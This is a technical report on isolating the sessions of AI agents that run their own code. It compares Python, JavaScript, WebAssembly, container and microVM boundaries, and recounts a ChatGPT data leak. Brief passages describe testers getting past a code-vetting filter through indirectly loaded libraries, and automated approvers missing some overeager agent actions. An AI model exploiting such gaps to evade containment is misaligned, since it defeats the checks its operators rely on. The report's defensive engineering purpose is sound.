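# Session isolation for AI agents that run their own code

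## Sessions, shared runtimes and what counts as a leak

Session isolation is the practice of keeping the work of one AI agent from affecting the work of others on the same system. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge et al., 2026) adopts Simon Willison's definition of an agent as a language model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". Many agents have a tool that runs code they write as they work. This code has bugs, as human code does. A bug may only waste one user's time, but on a machine shared with other agents it can also slow them down, corrupt their results or delete their files.

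A session is one run of work by an agent for one user or task, with its own start, end and state. A shared runtime is any interpreter, process, machine or service that runs code from more than one session. A session leak is any effect that one session has on another by a route nobody meant to provide. Leaks can happen by accident, but attackers use the same gaps. Engineers disagree about whether guarding against accidents requires as strong a boundary as guarding against attacks.

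### How an agent runs its own code

The cycle begins when the model receives a request and writes a piece of code. The software around the model, called the harness, passes the code to an interpreter, which runs it and returns whatever the code printed or an error message. The harness appends this result to the conversation record, and the model reads the updated record and writes the next piece of code. The cycle repeats until the model gives a final answer or reaches the step limit.

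Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents*, argued for this design when most agents still issued commands as text or JSON, a common notation for structured data. They compared the three formats on 82 tasks that typically needed several tools over several turns. The best model, a version of GPT-4, solved 74.4% of the tasks with code and 53.7% with text commands, and it needed about two fewer turns on average with code. The researchers attribute the advantage partly to code's ability to store an intermediate result in a variable and pass it to the next tool, or to apply one operation to every row of a table. They also credit error messages, which the model can use to correct its own code on the next turn.

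If the interpreter started afresh for every piece of code, the agent would have to reload its data and rebuild its intermediate results before each step. *Evaluating Agents Across Runtime Contracts* (2026) compares an interpreter that keeps variables from turn to turn with one that clears them, where the agent has to print what it needs and reconstruct it. *CaveAgent* (2026) describes an agent that holds large tables and graphs as live objects in a persistent Python process, so the model can refer to a table by name without repeating its contents. Some evidence suggests that keeping state also prevents errors. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026) reports that it cut the errors of its experimenting agent thirteenfold, to 91, though this result is self-reported and comes from a single system.

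Preserving state also helps an agent recover from errors. *I-PTC* (2026) describes an executor that keeps one dictionary of names and values for a whole task and runs code statement by statement. If the fifth statement fails, the results of the first four remain, and the agent can continue from there.

Files stay for much the same reason. Oracle's *Code Interpreter* documentation gives the example of a model that reads a file, analyses it, saves a chart and uses the chart later. Background processes stay too, since an agent building a website needs the test server it started to still be running when it tests the page.

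Commercial services limit how long a session's state lasts. OpenAI's *Code Interpreter* reuses an active environment from earlier in the conversation and discards its files and Python objects after 20 minutes without use. Anthropic's *Code execution tool* starts a new environment for each request unless the developer passes back the identifier of an earlier one. A reused environment keeps its files and, in newer versions of the tool, can also keep its Python variables.

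Persistent state causes a known problem for people who work in notebooks, who run cells out of order and lose track of what the variables hold. *I-PTC* considers this less of a problem for agents, because an agent's record contains all the code, outputs and errors in order. The argument holds only if the record covers everything run in the interpreter. If a second session runs code in the same interpreter, its commands go into its own record, which the first agent cannot read.

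### What two sessions can share

Two sessions can meet at several layers. The table lists them from the inside out.

| Layer | What it holds | How session A can affect session B |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreter globals and loaded modules | Named values, functions, libraries that Python loads once per process | A changes a library's default; B calls the library |
| Process settings | Working directory, environment variables, time zone, number format | A changes the working directory; B's file paths point elsewhere |
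| Files | Working folders, temporary files, caches, installed packages | A upgrades a package; B loads the new version |
| Running processes and ports | Background programs and the numbered addresses where they listen | A leaves a server on a port; B's server cannot start |
| Kernel | The core of the operating system, which handles requests for files, memory and network access | A exhausts a system-wide limit, or crashes the kernel |
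| Hardware | Processor time, memory, disk and network capacity | A's heavy job slows B |
| Outside services | Databases, code repositories, cloud accounts | A changes a table that B reads, or uses up a common quota |
| Stored memory | Notes that agents save for later sessions | A saves something false; B retrieves it |

The sessions need not overlap in time. A may have ended days before B began, as long as something A changed is still in place. Stored memory is meant to persist in this way. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes memory systems designed to carry user preferences, earlier work and facts beyond any single session. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) examines what coding agents leave behind less deliberately. In its experiments, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI create a file and, in the longer runs, return to the same session later and reopen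 the file. The researchers then check which processes are still running, which files remain and what session state each tool has saved. They judge each result from that inspection rather than from what the agent's tools reported.

Separating processes at one layer can leave them connected at another. AI Engineer's *Sandboxes and Execution Isolation*, an overview for developers, gives the example of an ordinary Linux process. A new process has its own memory, so it does not write to its parent's, but it inherits the parent's open files and connections unless someone marked them for closing. A program can therefore start with a working database connection that it did not open.

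### Two spreadsheets on one server

Suppose a company gives its staff an agent that analyses spreadsheets. One server runs the agent's code for everybody, in a single Python process that stays up for weeks. Session A belongs to a user in sales and session B to a user in purchasing.

A's spreadsheet comes from Germany, where "1.250" means one thousand two hundred and fifty, so A's code switches the process's number format to German. It then writes large intermediate tables in a loop, never removes them, and fills the disk. During its final cleanup, it deletes the folder one level above its own. That folder also holds B's working files and a directory of reference tables that the company has mounted from another machine.

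B's code converts text to numbers by the same process-wide setting, saves its results to the same disk and reads its input from that folder. B would observe the following:

- after the change of number format, a unit price of 1.250 becomes 1,250 and the total is far too high, with no error message;
- after the disk fills up, B's next attempt to save a file fails for lack of space;
- after the deletion, B's next attempt to open a spreadsheet fails because the file no longer exists.

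A's own totals come out right with this number format, and a reviewer who read A's code without knowing about B would probably approve the line that sets it.

### Containment as non-interference

Containment means that the effects of a session's code stay within stated limits, whatever the code does. Two early computer security papers provide most of what is needed to make this definition precise.

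Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how to run a program so that it cannot pass information to any program except its caller. His example was a customer who gives confidential data to a service program owned by someone else. The service might write the data to a permanent file, or to a temporary one that the service's owner reads before it is deleted. It might also send a message, encode a few bits in the bill, or vary its load on the machine so that another program can detect the pattern in the machine's performance. Lampson sorted these routes into storage, legitimate channels such as the bill, and covert channels, which were not intended to carry information.

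Lampson's starting rule was that a confined program must be memoryless, keeping nothing from one call to the next. An agent's interpreter breaks this rule on purpose at every step. For agents, the rule has to apply to the whole session, so state may pass between steps within a session but should not pass between sessions. Lampson also stated a rule that would be sufficient by itself, that a confined program must not call any other program. He rejected it as impractical because even harmless-looking requests to the operating system can carry information.

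Lampson's concern was data that gets out. Session B's wrong total is a different sort of harm, and for that the more useful idea is the one that Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, called noninterference. One group of users does not interfere with another if what the first group does has no effect on what the second can see. Their model is a machine with a set of states and a fixed initial state. One function gives the next state when a certain user issues a certain command, and another gives the output that a certain user sees in a certain state. With sessions in place of users, and in slightly simplified notation, their condition reads:

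$$\mathrm{obs}_B(w) = \mathrm{obs}_B(\mathrm{purge}_A(w)) \quad \text{for every } w$$

Here $w$ is a sequence of commands, each labeled with the session that issued it, which the machine runs from the initial state. The expression $\mathrm{purge}_A(w)$ is the same sequence with all of A's commands removed, and $\mathrm{obs}_B$ is the values, file contents and error messages that B can observe once the sequence has run. The two sides must be equal for every $w$, including those in which A's code behaves as badly as it can. Because a sequence may stop anywhere, the condition covers B's intermediate results as well as its final answer.

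In the example, let $w$ consist of three commands: B loads its price list, A sets the German number format, and B adds up the prices. The purged sequence has only B's two commands. B reads one price as 1,250 with A's command and as 1.25 without it. The two sides differ, so the server does not contain A.

Goguen and Meseguer apply the same condition to commands that create, write, modify or delete a file. If those commands do not interfere with a user, no use of them can change what that user reads from the file, and if the file did not exist at the start, the user will always find that it does not exist.

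Most organisations want some influence between sessions. Suppose that A corrects an exchange rate in a common table, a person reviews the correction, and B uses it the next day. This is a permitted channel. Goguen and Meseguer handle such cases under the name "channel control": two groups may communicate only through a certain set of commands, and all their other commands must not interfere. If $K$ is the set of channel commands, the purge now removes only those of A's commands that lie outside $K$:

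$$\mathrm{obs}_B(w) = \mathrm{obs}_B(\mathrm{purge}_{A,\,\text{not }K}(w)) \quad \text{for every } w$$

The command that merges the corrected rate belongs to $K$, along with the content it carries. It therefore appears on both sides of the equation, so its effect on B does not count as a leak.

Whether a shared server passes depends on what $\mathrm{obs}_B$ includes. If it includes exact timing, hardly any will pass, because A's use of the processor always shifts B's running time a little. Lampson observed that any nonzero effect of this kind, however small, can carry information reliably. Lecture notes from Purdue University give a stream cipher as an example of why noninterference may be too strong a requirement. If the concern is accidental damage, it seems reasonable to require that B's results match exactly and that its running time stay within a stated limit.

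The formula also treats B's commands as fixed. A language model may write different code each time it is given the same prompt, so two runs of B can differ without any leak. This matters to engineers who test the condition by running B with and without A.

### Four kinds of leak

Session leaks differ in what happens to B, and the differences matter because a safeguard against one kind may do nothing about another.

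In a leak of state, B computes something wrong because A changed a value, setting, library or file that B's code uses, as in the German number format example. In a leak of resources, A uses up the disk, memory or processor time, so B slows down or crashes, though its result would be correct if it could finish.

A data leak occurs when B's code finds something A left behind. B might list the temporary folder, find A's customer file and include it in its analysis. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) defines the corresponding violation as information from one context appearing in another whose permission boundaries do not cover it. Its example is a customer service agent that loads one user's account balance and later mentions it to a different user. This kind of leak harms A's user and may not harm B's user at all.

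Lastly, A can alter something outside the runtime that B relies on. A's deletion reached the company's reference tables on another machine, which affects every session that reads those tables, even one with its own server. The same command destroyed B's local working files, which is a leak of state, so one line of code can cause more than one kind of leak.

The agent's loop is well suited to handling a crash. The interpreter returns an error, the error enters the record, and the model tries to fix the problem. This can go wrong in a shared runtime, because the model tends to look for the fault in its own code, and B's code was correct. Still, the error shows that something failed, whereas a wrong number looks exactly like a right one. The model takes it as the result of the step, bases the next steps on it and puts it in the summary.

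Lampson thought wrong outputs were in one respect easier to deal with than data leaks, because the dissatisfied customer at least has the incorrect output as evidence. But the customer has to recognize that the output is wrong, and B's user asked for the total because they did not know it. They may well notice an error by a factor of a thousand, but probably not a changed rounding rule or a time zone that is off by an hour. Even the deletion can go unnoticed. If B's code adds up every spreadsheet it finds in a folder and some have been deleted, it returns a total for the rest and reports success.

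### Boundaries, and where to put them

Engineers have several kinds of boundary to choose from, and each separates different layers.

An isolate is a separate heap (the memory that holds a program's objects) and set of globals inside one process. V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome, provides them. Code in one isolate can't access another's variables, but the isolates share the process and everything outside it.

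A container is a group of processes that has its own view of files, processes and network but shares the host's kernel. Linux creates this view with kernel namespaces, each of which gives the group its own version of one kind of resource, such as process numbers or network addresses. Another kernel feature, control groups, limits the group's processor time and memory. How much a container separates depends on its configuration. In Docker, a host folder attached to a container is writable by default, as AI Engineer points out, so two containers with the same folder attached can still delete each other's files.

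A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own kernel, built to start quickly. The best-known example is Firecracker, which Amazon Web Services announced in 2018. If a process crashes its microVM's kernel, the host's kernel keeps running. However, microVMs on the same host still share its hardware. AI Engineer notes that a Firecracker guest that constantly forces its data out to disk can put load on the host's storage, and that operators need to set limits on this.

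Product names do not always follow these definitions. In its documentation, OpenAI calls its execution environment a container but describes it as "a fully sandboxed virtual machine".

None of these boundaries by itself covers the two outermost layers. Code running in a microVM with a password to the company database can damage the database as much as code running in a plain process can. A boundary can also cause errors if the agent does not account for it. Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes assumes two separate execution environments share state, and advises developers to tell the model to pass results between them explicitly.

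There are broadly four positions on where the main boundary belongs.

- **Inside the shared runtime.** Sessions run side by side on common infrastructure, and each gets an isolate, a set of variables or a process of its own, because such boundaries are cheap and quick to create.
- **At a separate kernel or virtual machine.** Each session gets its own machine, which the operator destroys at the end; *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) takes this line, on the grounds that containers share a kernel and that a sandbox which persists across users becomes a channel for contamination between sessions.
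- **At a checkpoint.** Sessions may work in a common space as long as the system saves its state and can return to it, as in the designs in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) that wrap an agent's actions in reversible units.
- **At credentials and shared services.** The worst damage happens outside the runtime, so the priority is to restrict what a session can reach, a principle that *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (2026) applies to every session, tool and extension.

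## The case for light boundaries inside one shared runtime

Engineers who keep sessions in one runtime mostly expect those sessions to be related. For example, one agent writes a web application, another runs its tests and a third updates the manual, all for the same person. The agents need the same files and often the same data, so isolating them would mean copying things back and forth. They still need protection against collisions, such as two agents using one variable name for different things. A language runtime or a shell can provide that with very little overhead.

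Leaks between such sessions also do less harm. If one session finds a file another left behind, the file belongs to the same user, so nobody has learned anything they shouldn't. But a wrong total is just as wrong when both sessions work for one person.

### What related sessions gain by sharing

Suppose ten sessions analyse the same table, which uses 2 GB of memory. On ten separate machines, each session has to load its own copy, and together they use 20 GB. In one Python process, all ten can share a single copy, as long as none of them changes it.

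A shared runtime can also save work when an agent tries several solutions to one problem. Some coding agents keep a tree of attempts, in which each branch needs its own version of the files. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) describes how two of them manage this. DARS-Agent works in a Docker container. To return to an earlier step, it resets the container and reruns every command up to that point, so returning to step 30 means rerunning 30 commands. To limit this repetition, it branches only at certain kinds of action. Moatless Tools records file changes in memory instead of writing them to disk, and each new branch starts with a copy of its parent's record, so it can branch at any step without rerunning anything. However, such a record covers only the changes that pass through it, and a program that the agent runs could still write to the real disk.

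Light boundaries start quickly and take little memory. Cloudflare runs its customers' JavaScript in isolates. *Cloud Computing without Containers* (2018), by Cloudflare employee Zack Bloom, puts an isolate's start-up time at 5 milliseconds and its memory at about 3 MB, compared with 35 MB for a minimal program on Amazon's Lambda service. These figures are eight years old, come from the vendor, and describe small programs that answer web requests. A slower start once per session would add little delay for an agent that already waits several seconds for the model at every step. Start-up time and memory matter more if the system creates a new boundary for every piece of code or keeps thousands of idle sessions open. For the ten sessions with the 2 GB table, the savings from lighter boundaries are trivial compared with the memory saved by keeping a single copy of the table.

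Containers and microVMs have drawbacks besides start-up time. According to *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026), they also require extra privileges on the machine and someone to manage their images, the packaged file systems from which they start.

Sandboxing also takes users time and effort. In *SideKernel*, Prasakis (2026) surveyed 80 people, mostly engineers he reached through his professional network, a startup community in Zurich and Georgia Tech. Of the 68 who used coding agents, 26 ran them in a sandbox, 7 had done so in the past and 35 never had. The 33 who had used sandboxes most often complained about getting ports and network connections to work (8), having to set up their tools and logins again (8), and moving files between the sandbox and their own machine (7). A session in a shared workspace avoids most of these problems because its tools and files are already there.

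Prasakis treats these results as anecdotal. They are also weak evidence that people have considered stronger isolation and found a light boundary sufficient, since 60% of those who had never used a sandbox had never considered one. Shared files are so useful that even his own product, a microVM sandbox, attaches the user's current folder automatically, and he accepts the risk that the agent may destroy anything in it.

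### Separate variables in one Python interpreter

The lightest boundary uses Python's built-in function `exec`, which runs code supplied as text. The caller can pass it a dictionary to hold the code's global variables, and a server can keep one dictionary per session. Snow (2023), in *PEP 734*, a design document for Python, notes that `exec` does not clear the dictionary before or after running the code. An agent's variables therefore last from step to step. Each additional dictionary takes up a few hundred bytes and practically no time to create.

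In the program below, sessions A and B each have a dictionary. Because A's data contains outliers, A replaces the mean function in Python's `statistics` library with the median function for use in its later calculations. B needs the ordinary mean.

```python
a, b = {}, {}                            # one set of globals per session

exec("rate = 1.07", b)                   # B sets its tax rate
exec("""
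import os, statistics
rate = 1.19                              # A uses the same variable name
statistics.mean = statistics.median      # A patches a library function
os.chdir("/tmp")                         # A changes the working directory
os.environ["TZ"] = "Asia/Tokyo"          # A changes an environment variable
""", a)
exec("""
import os, statistics
print(rate, statistics.mean([1, 2, 9]), os.getcwd(), os.environ.get("TZ"))
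""", b)
```

On Linux, B's last line prints `1.07 2 /tmp Asia/Tokyo`. The boundary protected B's tax rate, 1.07, but A's code changed the other three values. Without A's code, the line would print a mean of 4, the directory in which the server started and, if nobody had set a time zone variable, `None`.

Neither assignment overwrites the other's tax rate because `exec` stores each name in the dictionary it receives, so `a` and `b` each have their own `rate`.

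The patched function reaches B because the two dictionaries keep names separate but share the objects those names refer to. When A imports `statistics`, Python loads the library and adds it to the interpreter's list of loaded modules. When B imports it, Python finds it in that list and returns the same module, so the `statistics` entries in both dictionaries refer to one object. A's assignment changes an attribute of that object, so B's next call returns the median.

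The operating system kernel, not Python, stores the working directory. It keeps one for each process and uses it to resolve relative paths such as `data/prices.csv`. `os.chdir` changes the working directory, and `os.getcwd` returns it. Both sessions run in one process, so they share the same working directory.

The environment variable reaches B in two ways. First, A and B share the `os` module, including `os.environ`, for the same reason that they share `statistics`. Second, setting a variable in `os.environ` also changes the process's environment, which every program the process starts will inherit. B would be affected even if it never read `os.environ` and only started another program that formats dates.

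All of these changes outlast session A. The server can delete A's dictionary, but `statistics.mean` will keep returning medians until someone restarts the process or restores the original function.

A server could restore the directory and the environment after every step. This works as long as only one session's code runs at a time and the server's author has thought of everything a session might change. The author also has to protect the server itself. Snow notes that an exception the session's code does not catch passes out of `exec` to the caller. Scripts often end with `sys.exit()`, which raises an exception that Python's usual catch-all, `except Exception`, does not catch. If A's code calls `sys.exit()` and the server runs that code on its main thread with only this catch-all around it, the server stops and B's session ends too.

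### A separate interpreter for each session

Python can also run several interpreters, usually called subinterpreters, inside one process. Snow dates the feature to 1997, but for most of that time only programs written in C could use it. Python 3.14 made it available to ordinary Python code through the `concurrent.interpreters` module.

Each interpreter has its own modules, classes, functions and variables. If two interpreters import `statistics`, each loads its own copy, so patching one doesn't change the other. An interpreter also keeps its state between pieces of code and returns the full error message if the code fails.

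Subinterpreters also reduce one kind of resource leak. Ordinarily, a lock allows only one thread in a Python process to run Python code at a time. *PEP 684* (Snow, 2022) proposed a separate lock for each interpreter, and Python 3.12 adopted it. A long calculation in A's interpreter no longer holds up B's, provided that they run on different threads and the machine has a spare processor core. The change required separate bookkeeping for each interpreter's memory, and in a rough trial Snow found that this caused essentially no slowdown.

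Separate interpreters still share some state across the whole process. Snow lists memory, open files and environment variables, and writes that there are "no plans to change this". The interpreters also share the working directory. If A and B run the example in separate interpreters that both existed before A's code began, B's last line prints `1.07 4 /tmp None`. The mean is correct again, but the directory is still wrong. `None` looks correct because each interpreter has its own `os.environ`, but programs that B starts will inherit A's time zone.

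Compiled libraries are another difficulty. Many Python packages contain parts written in C, and some of those keep data in variables shared by the whole process. Snow warns that such packages may crash when several interpreters use them or, worse, behave inconsistently. By default, a new interpreter therefore will not load a compiled package that has not declared support for multiple interpreters, even if the package would have worked. According to the documentation for Python's *concurrent.interpreters*, not all packages support multiple interpreters yet. A data-analysis agent relies heavily on compiled packages, so an operator would have to check each one.

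The stronger boundary also reduces the memory savings of a shared runtime. When one interpreter passes an object to another, Python normally makes a copy, so ten interpreters with the 2 GB table would again need 20 GB. Interpreters can share raw blocks of memory directly, but Python does not prevent two of them from writing to the same block at once, and Snow leaves that to the programmer.

### JavaScript contexts, isolates and WebAssembly

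Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside the browser, has a `vm` module that is roughly comparable to `exec` with separate globals. According to Node.js' *VM (executing JavaScript)*, code run through the module has a different context with a different global object. The host program supplies an object whose properties become the code's global variables, and any changes the code makes to these variables appear on that object.

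Unlike a Python dictionary, a new context starts with its own copies of the language's built-in objects. The host supplies everything else. If it gives two sessions the same file-handling module, one session's patch to that module affects the other, as with `statistics`. The contexts also share a heap and normally a thread, so an endless loop in one blocks the others unless the host has set a time limit.

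V8 isolates also separate the heap, so patching a function in one isolate doesn't affect the others. But by default, V8 ends the whole process when one isolate runs out of memory. The host determines whether A can change the working directory. In Node, each worker thread has its own isolate and, by default, its own copy of the environment variables, and code in a worker cannot change the working directory.

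WebAssembly is a compact instruction format that compilers can produce from C, Rust and other languages. A running copy of a WebAssembly program, called an instance, has its own memory and global variables. Under the WebAssembly specification, an instance can access its surroundings only through functions that the host supplies. If the host supplies no function for opening files, the code cannot open any. An agent that writes Python needs a Python interpreter and packages compiled to WebAssembly. It cannot use subinterpreters there, because `concurrent.interpreters` does not work on WebAssembly.

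The table lists the mechanisms roughly from weakest to strongest. The last column refers to the three changes in the Python example, or to their equivalents in the other languages.

| Mechanism | Separate for each session | Shared | What still reaches B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary of globals for `exec` | Names of variables, functions and modules | Loaded modules, built-in functions, interpreter lock, process settings | Patched function, working directory, environment variable |
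| Python subinterpreter | Modules, classes, functions, variables and, since Python 3.12, the lock | Process memory, open files, process environment, working directory | Working directory; environment variable, through programs that B starts |
| Node `vm` context | Global object and the language's built-in objects | Heap, usually the thread, any object the host gives to both | Whatever passes through objects the host gives to both |
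| V8 isolate | Heap and globals | Process, and the files and settings behind the host's functions | Directory and environment, if the host lets code change them |
| WebAssembly instance | Memory and globals, unless the host connects them | Process, and the files and settings behind the host's functions | Only what the host's functions allow |

Running each session in an ordinary operating-system process would stop all three changes, because every process has its own loaded modules, working directory and environment. A process uses more memory than a second interpreter, and sessions would still share the disk. Wang and Zheng's Sandlock is a sandbox for ordinary Linux processes that restricts which files, network addresses and system calls they can use. It needs no administrator rights or container image. The kernel enforces most of its rules, which are fixed in advance, and a small supervising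 program handles decisions that depend on what the code does as it runs.

### Cloudflare's sessions

Cloudflare applies a light boundary to shells in its Sandbox service, where a sandbox is a container that holds the workspace of one user or one task. Cloudflare's developer guide *Session management* uses "session" to mean a shell inside a sandbox. One sandbox can have many shells, much as one computer can have several terminal tabs open. This meaning of "session" is narrower than the one used elsewhere in this report, because an agent's whole run of work may use one shell or several.

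Each shell has its own variables and working directory, so setting a variable or changing directory in one doesn't affect the others. All the shells share the same files and running processes. One shell can read a file that another has just written, and a web server started in one is visible from the others.

This arrangement fits the related sessions described at the beginning. In Cloudflare's example, a build shell and a test shell have different settings and starting directories. The test shell can immediately use the build shell's output, and neither has to reset the directory after the other. Changes to the directory and the environment, two of the three in the Python example, therefore can't pass from one shell to the other. A patch to a library in memory can't either, unless the code writes it to disk.

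Cloudflare warns that emptying the workspace in one shell deletes the files for every shell in the sandbox. The same accident destroyed B's files in the spreadsheet example.

Cloudflare also suggests using separate shells to keep credentials apart. For example, an agent writes a web server in a shell that has the model provider's key, and the server then runs in a second shell without the key. The server can't print the key by mistake when it lists its environment variables, but it can still read the key from a configuration file if the agent has saved it there.

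If a command names a shell that does not exist, the service creates a new shell with default settings and runs the command there instead of returning an error. If an agent keeps using the name of a deleted shell, its commands will therefore run in the default directory without its earlier variables, and a relative path may lead to the wrong file.

Commands that don't specify a shell run in a default one, which keeps its working directory and variables between commands. Two agents that both leave out the shell name would share that state. Developers can turn off the default shell so that these commands no longer inherit state from each other. Cloudflare recommends always turning it off and plans to make that the standard setting in a future version.

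### Which boundaries coding agents use

Studies of source code show how common the different boundaries are, but they focus on protecting the user's machine from the agent and provide less evidence about how well sessions are protected from each other.

*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compared the July 2026 versions of eleven agents. It rated five, Mistral Vibe, Pi, OpenCode, Aider and OpenClaw, as having no sandbox of their own. Claude Code has one that the user must switch on. Codex and Gemini CLI can restrict commands with operating-system features on Linux, macOS and Windows. OpenHands and Mini-SWE-Agent offer containers among other options. Hermes can send commands to several kinds of container or remote machine, but adds no operating-system isolation when it runs them locally.

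Rombaut studied thirteen open-source agents. Five ran their commands in Docker containers, and three, Gemini CLI, Aider and OpenCode, ran them in the user's own shell with no isolation. Codex used the operating system's isolation features, and mini-swe-agent started a new shell for each command. Moatless Tools kept its changes in memory, and Cline relied on checkpoints. In Agentless, the model never runs commands of its own choosing.

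The two studies disagree about Gemini CLI, perhaps because the agent changed between the versions they examined. They may also have counted optional features differently. For example, Rombaut describes how mini-swe-agent runs on the user's machine, while Barbaste and colleagues list the containers it can use. In these small, non-random samples, roughly a quarter to a half of the agents run commands with no boundary beyond what the operating system gives any program.

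Two sessions with "no isolation" are still partly separated. If a developer opens two copies of Aider on a laptop, the operating system runs them as separate processes, each with its own memory, working directory and environment. They share files, ports and the processor. Mini-swe-agent goes a little further by running each command in a separate shell, so a change of directory doesn't carry over to the next command even within one session. Most collisions between coding agents on a developer's machine will therefore happen in the file system, where the language-level mechanisms offer no protection once the agents' code can write to the same folder.

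Language-level boundaries seem to be rare in agent sandboxes. Prasakis lists 22, including his own. Twelve give the agent a separate kernel, seven share the host's kernel by default, and one offers both. The other two, Capsule and pctx, rely on a language runtime. Capsule uses WebAssembly, and pctx combines a V8 isolate with a container. Prasakis compiled the list while looking for products similar to his microVM sandbox, so the proportions may not reflect the market.

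Barbaste and colleagues report a narrower use in Codex, which can run tool calls as code in V8. A short script that calls three tools and combines their answers needs no compiler or package manager, so it can run comfortably inside a language runtime. Building and testing a large program requires both, plus a disk and the ability to start other programs, so an isolate seems unlikely to replace an ordinary process there.

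### Sessions of different users

A shared runtime that serves strangers carries a different risk. ChatGPT was an early example, though no agent-written code was involved. On 20 March 2023, OpenAI took the service offline because some users could see the titles of other people's conversations. Four days later, OpenAI explained in *March 20 ChatGPT outage* that the fault lay in redis-py, an open-source library that connects Python programs to Redis, a fast data store.

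OpenAI's servers kept user information in Redis, and requests from many users shared a pool of connections to it. For each request, the server sent a query over a connection and then read the reply. If the server cancelled a request between those two steps, the reply stayed on the connection. The next request to use that connection could then receive it, even if that request came from a different user. Usually the leftover data was the wrong type and the user saw an error. When it was the expected type, the server accepted it as valid and showed one user's data to another.

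That morning, OpenAI made a change to its servers that greatly increased the number of cancelled requests. The company found that the bug may have exposed payment details of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour period. These included names, email addresses, payment addresses and the last four digits of card numbers. OpenAI said that full card numbers were not exposed.

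Separate variables for each user would not have prevented this, because the leftover answer was in a connection that all users shared. An engineer who prefers light boundaries could fairly point out that the remedy was also light. OpenAI fixed the library and added a check that data from the store belongs to the user who requested it. But such a check is needed everywhere users' data can mix, and in March 2023 the place without one was a library that OpenAI had not written.

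Such checks are harder to rely on when agents run their own code, because that code may be able to alter them. Pirch and colleagues examined four OpenClaw-type agents, which have broad access to a user's files and accounts. In all four, the part that controls file access had the same privileges as the part that processes incoming text. A shared Python process has a similar weakness even when nobody is attacking it. If the server checks file paths with a function from a common library and A's code patches that function, the server's check changes too.

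The developers of light boundaries advise against using them to separate users. Python's developers state that interpreters in one process can never be strictly isolated, because little restricts memory access within a process. They advise against using multiple interpreters in security-sensitive situations where one interpreter should not have access to another's data. The Node.js documentation warns that the `vm` module "is not a security mechanism" and should not be used to run untrusted code.

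Cloudflare likewise does not consider its shells a security boundary between users, because the shells share files and processes. It recommends separate sandboxes for different users, for untrusted code and for work that needs its own share of the machine's resources. Its sample code gives each user a sandbox whose name includes the user's ID.

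## The case for a separate kernel or virtual machine per session

Cloudflare advises putting different users in different sandboxes. Supporters of the second view extend this advice to sessions. They would give each session an environment that shares as little as possible with any other, even one belonging to the same user, and destroy it when the session ends.

The main argument for isolating each session this way is that nobody can reliably vet an agent's code before it runs. NVIDIA's *How Code Execution Drives Key Risks in Agentic AI Systems* describes how the company's security testers examined an internal tool that turned questions about data into Python code and ran it. The library behind the tool first checked the code for dangerous operations, but the testers bypassed the check through other libraries that the approved ones had loaded. NVIDIA concluded that fixed filters can't anticipate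 everything generated code may do. It recommends a sandbox for each execution, so that harmful code, whether "malicious or unintended", affects only one session or user.

That test was an attack, but vetting can also miss accidents, for a different reason. The fault may not be visible in the code. A reviewer or a filter would have to know what every other session was doing to reject A's change of number format.

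Supervising the agent while it works also lets mistakes through. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved about 93% of permission requests and paid less attention the more requests they saw. The approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most requests may have been harmless. Anthropic later added a model that approves safer actions automatically, but by the company's count it misses about 17% of "overeager" actions. Anthropic therefore relies first on the limits of the environment, which apply whatever the agent or the user decides.

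*Containing the Autonomous Operator* applies the same reasoning to agents that manage servers. It assumes that an attacker may control everything the agent does, but also lists "benign failure", in which the model makes a mistake or gets stuck in a loop on its own. The paper doesn't measure how often either happens.

### The spreadsheet example in a container

If the company moves A and B into separate containers on the same server, each session has its own Python process, so A's number format cannot affect B.

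The effects of the deletion and the full disk depend on namespaces and control groups, the two kernel features behind containers. *Losing the Beat* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) explains what each one does. A mount namespace gives each container its own tree of attached file systems. When A's cleanup deletes the folder above its own, the kernel looks up that path in A's tree and finds only what the operator has put there. B's working files survive because they are in a different tree. But if the operator has attached the company's reference tables to that folder with write access, A's command still deletes them.

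Control groups track the resources each container uses. When a container's code asks for memory, the kernel checks whether the request would take the container's control group over its limit. If so, the request fails. Otherwise the kernel labels the new memory with that control group and adds it to the group's total. By contrast, a group that has used up its share of processor time waits for the next cycle.

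Disk space needs its own limit. The storage control group limits how fast a container reads and writes, not how much it stores, so a container could still fill a shared disk, only more slowly. The sample sandbox in *Containing the Autonomous Operator* therefore caps temporary files at 512 MB, in addition to limiting processor use to one core and memory to 1 GB.

With these settings, all three of A's mistakes stay in A's container, except for any damage to the reference tables. But the two containers still share one kernel, so if A's code triggers a bug that crashes the kernel, B stops too. B also stops if A exhausts a kernel resource that no control group counts. Li and colleagues cite several earlier studies that found gaps of this kind in control groups.

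### Under gVisor and in a microVM

gVisor is an open-source program that stands between a container and the host's kernel. It is a user-space kernel, meaning that it does much of a kernel's work but runs as an ordinary process. When A's code opens a file, gVisor receives the request and handles it, and it asks the host's kernel only for the operations it can't perform itself. B's container has its own copy of gVisor. If A makes a request that crashes gVisor, A's container ends and B's continues.

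The host's kernel still runs underneath, but A's code no longer calls it directly. The two sessions also share memory, processors and disk, so the operator still has to limit how much each one uses. The extra step slows down programs that make many system calls. Installing a package with thousands of small files would slow down more than multiplying large tables in memory.

In a microVM, session A's code runs on its own complete kernel. A hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines on a physical machine, provides a virtual disk, a virtual network card and a set amount of memory. If A's intermediate tables fill its virtual disk, A can't save more files, but session B's disk has as much room as before, provided the host has enough real storage for both. If A's kernel crashes, only A's virtual machine stops. Kata Containers, an open-source project, applies this design to containers by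 starting each group of them inside a small virtual machine.

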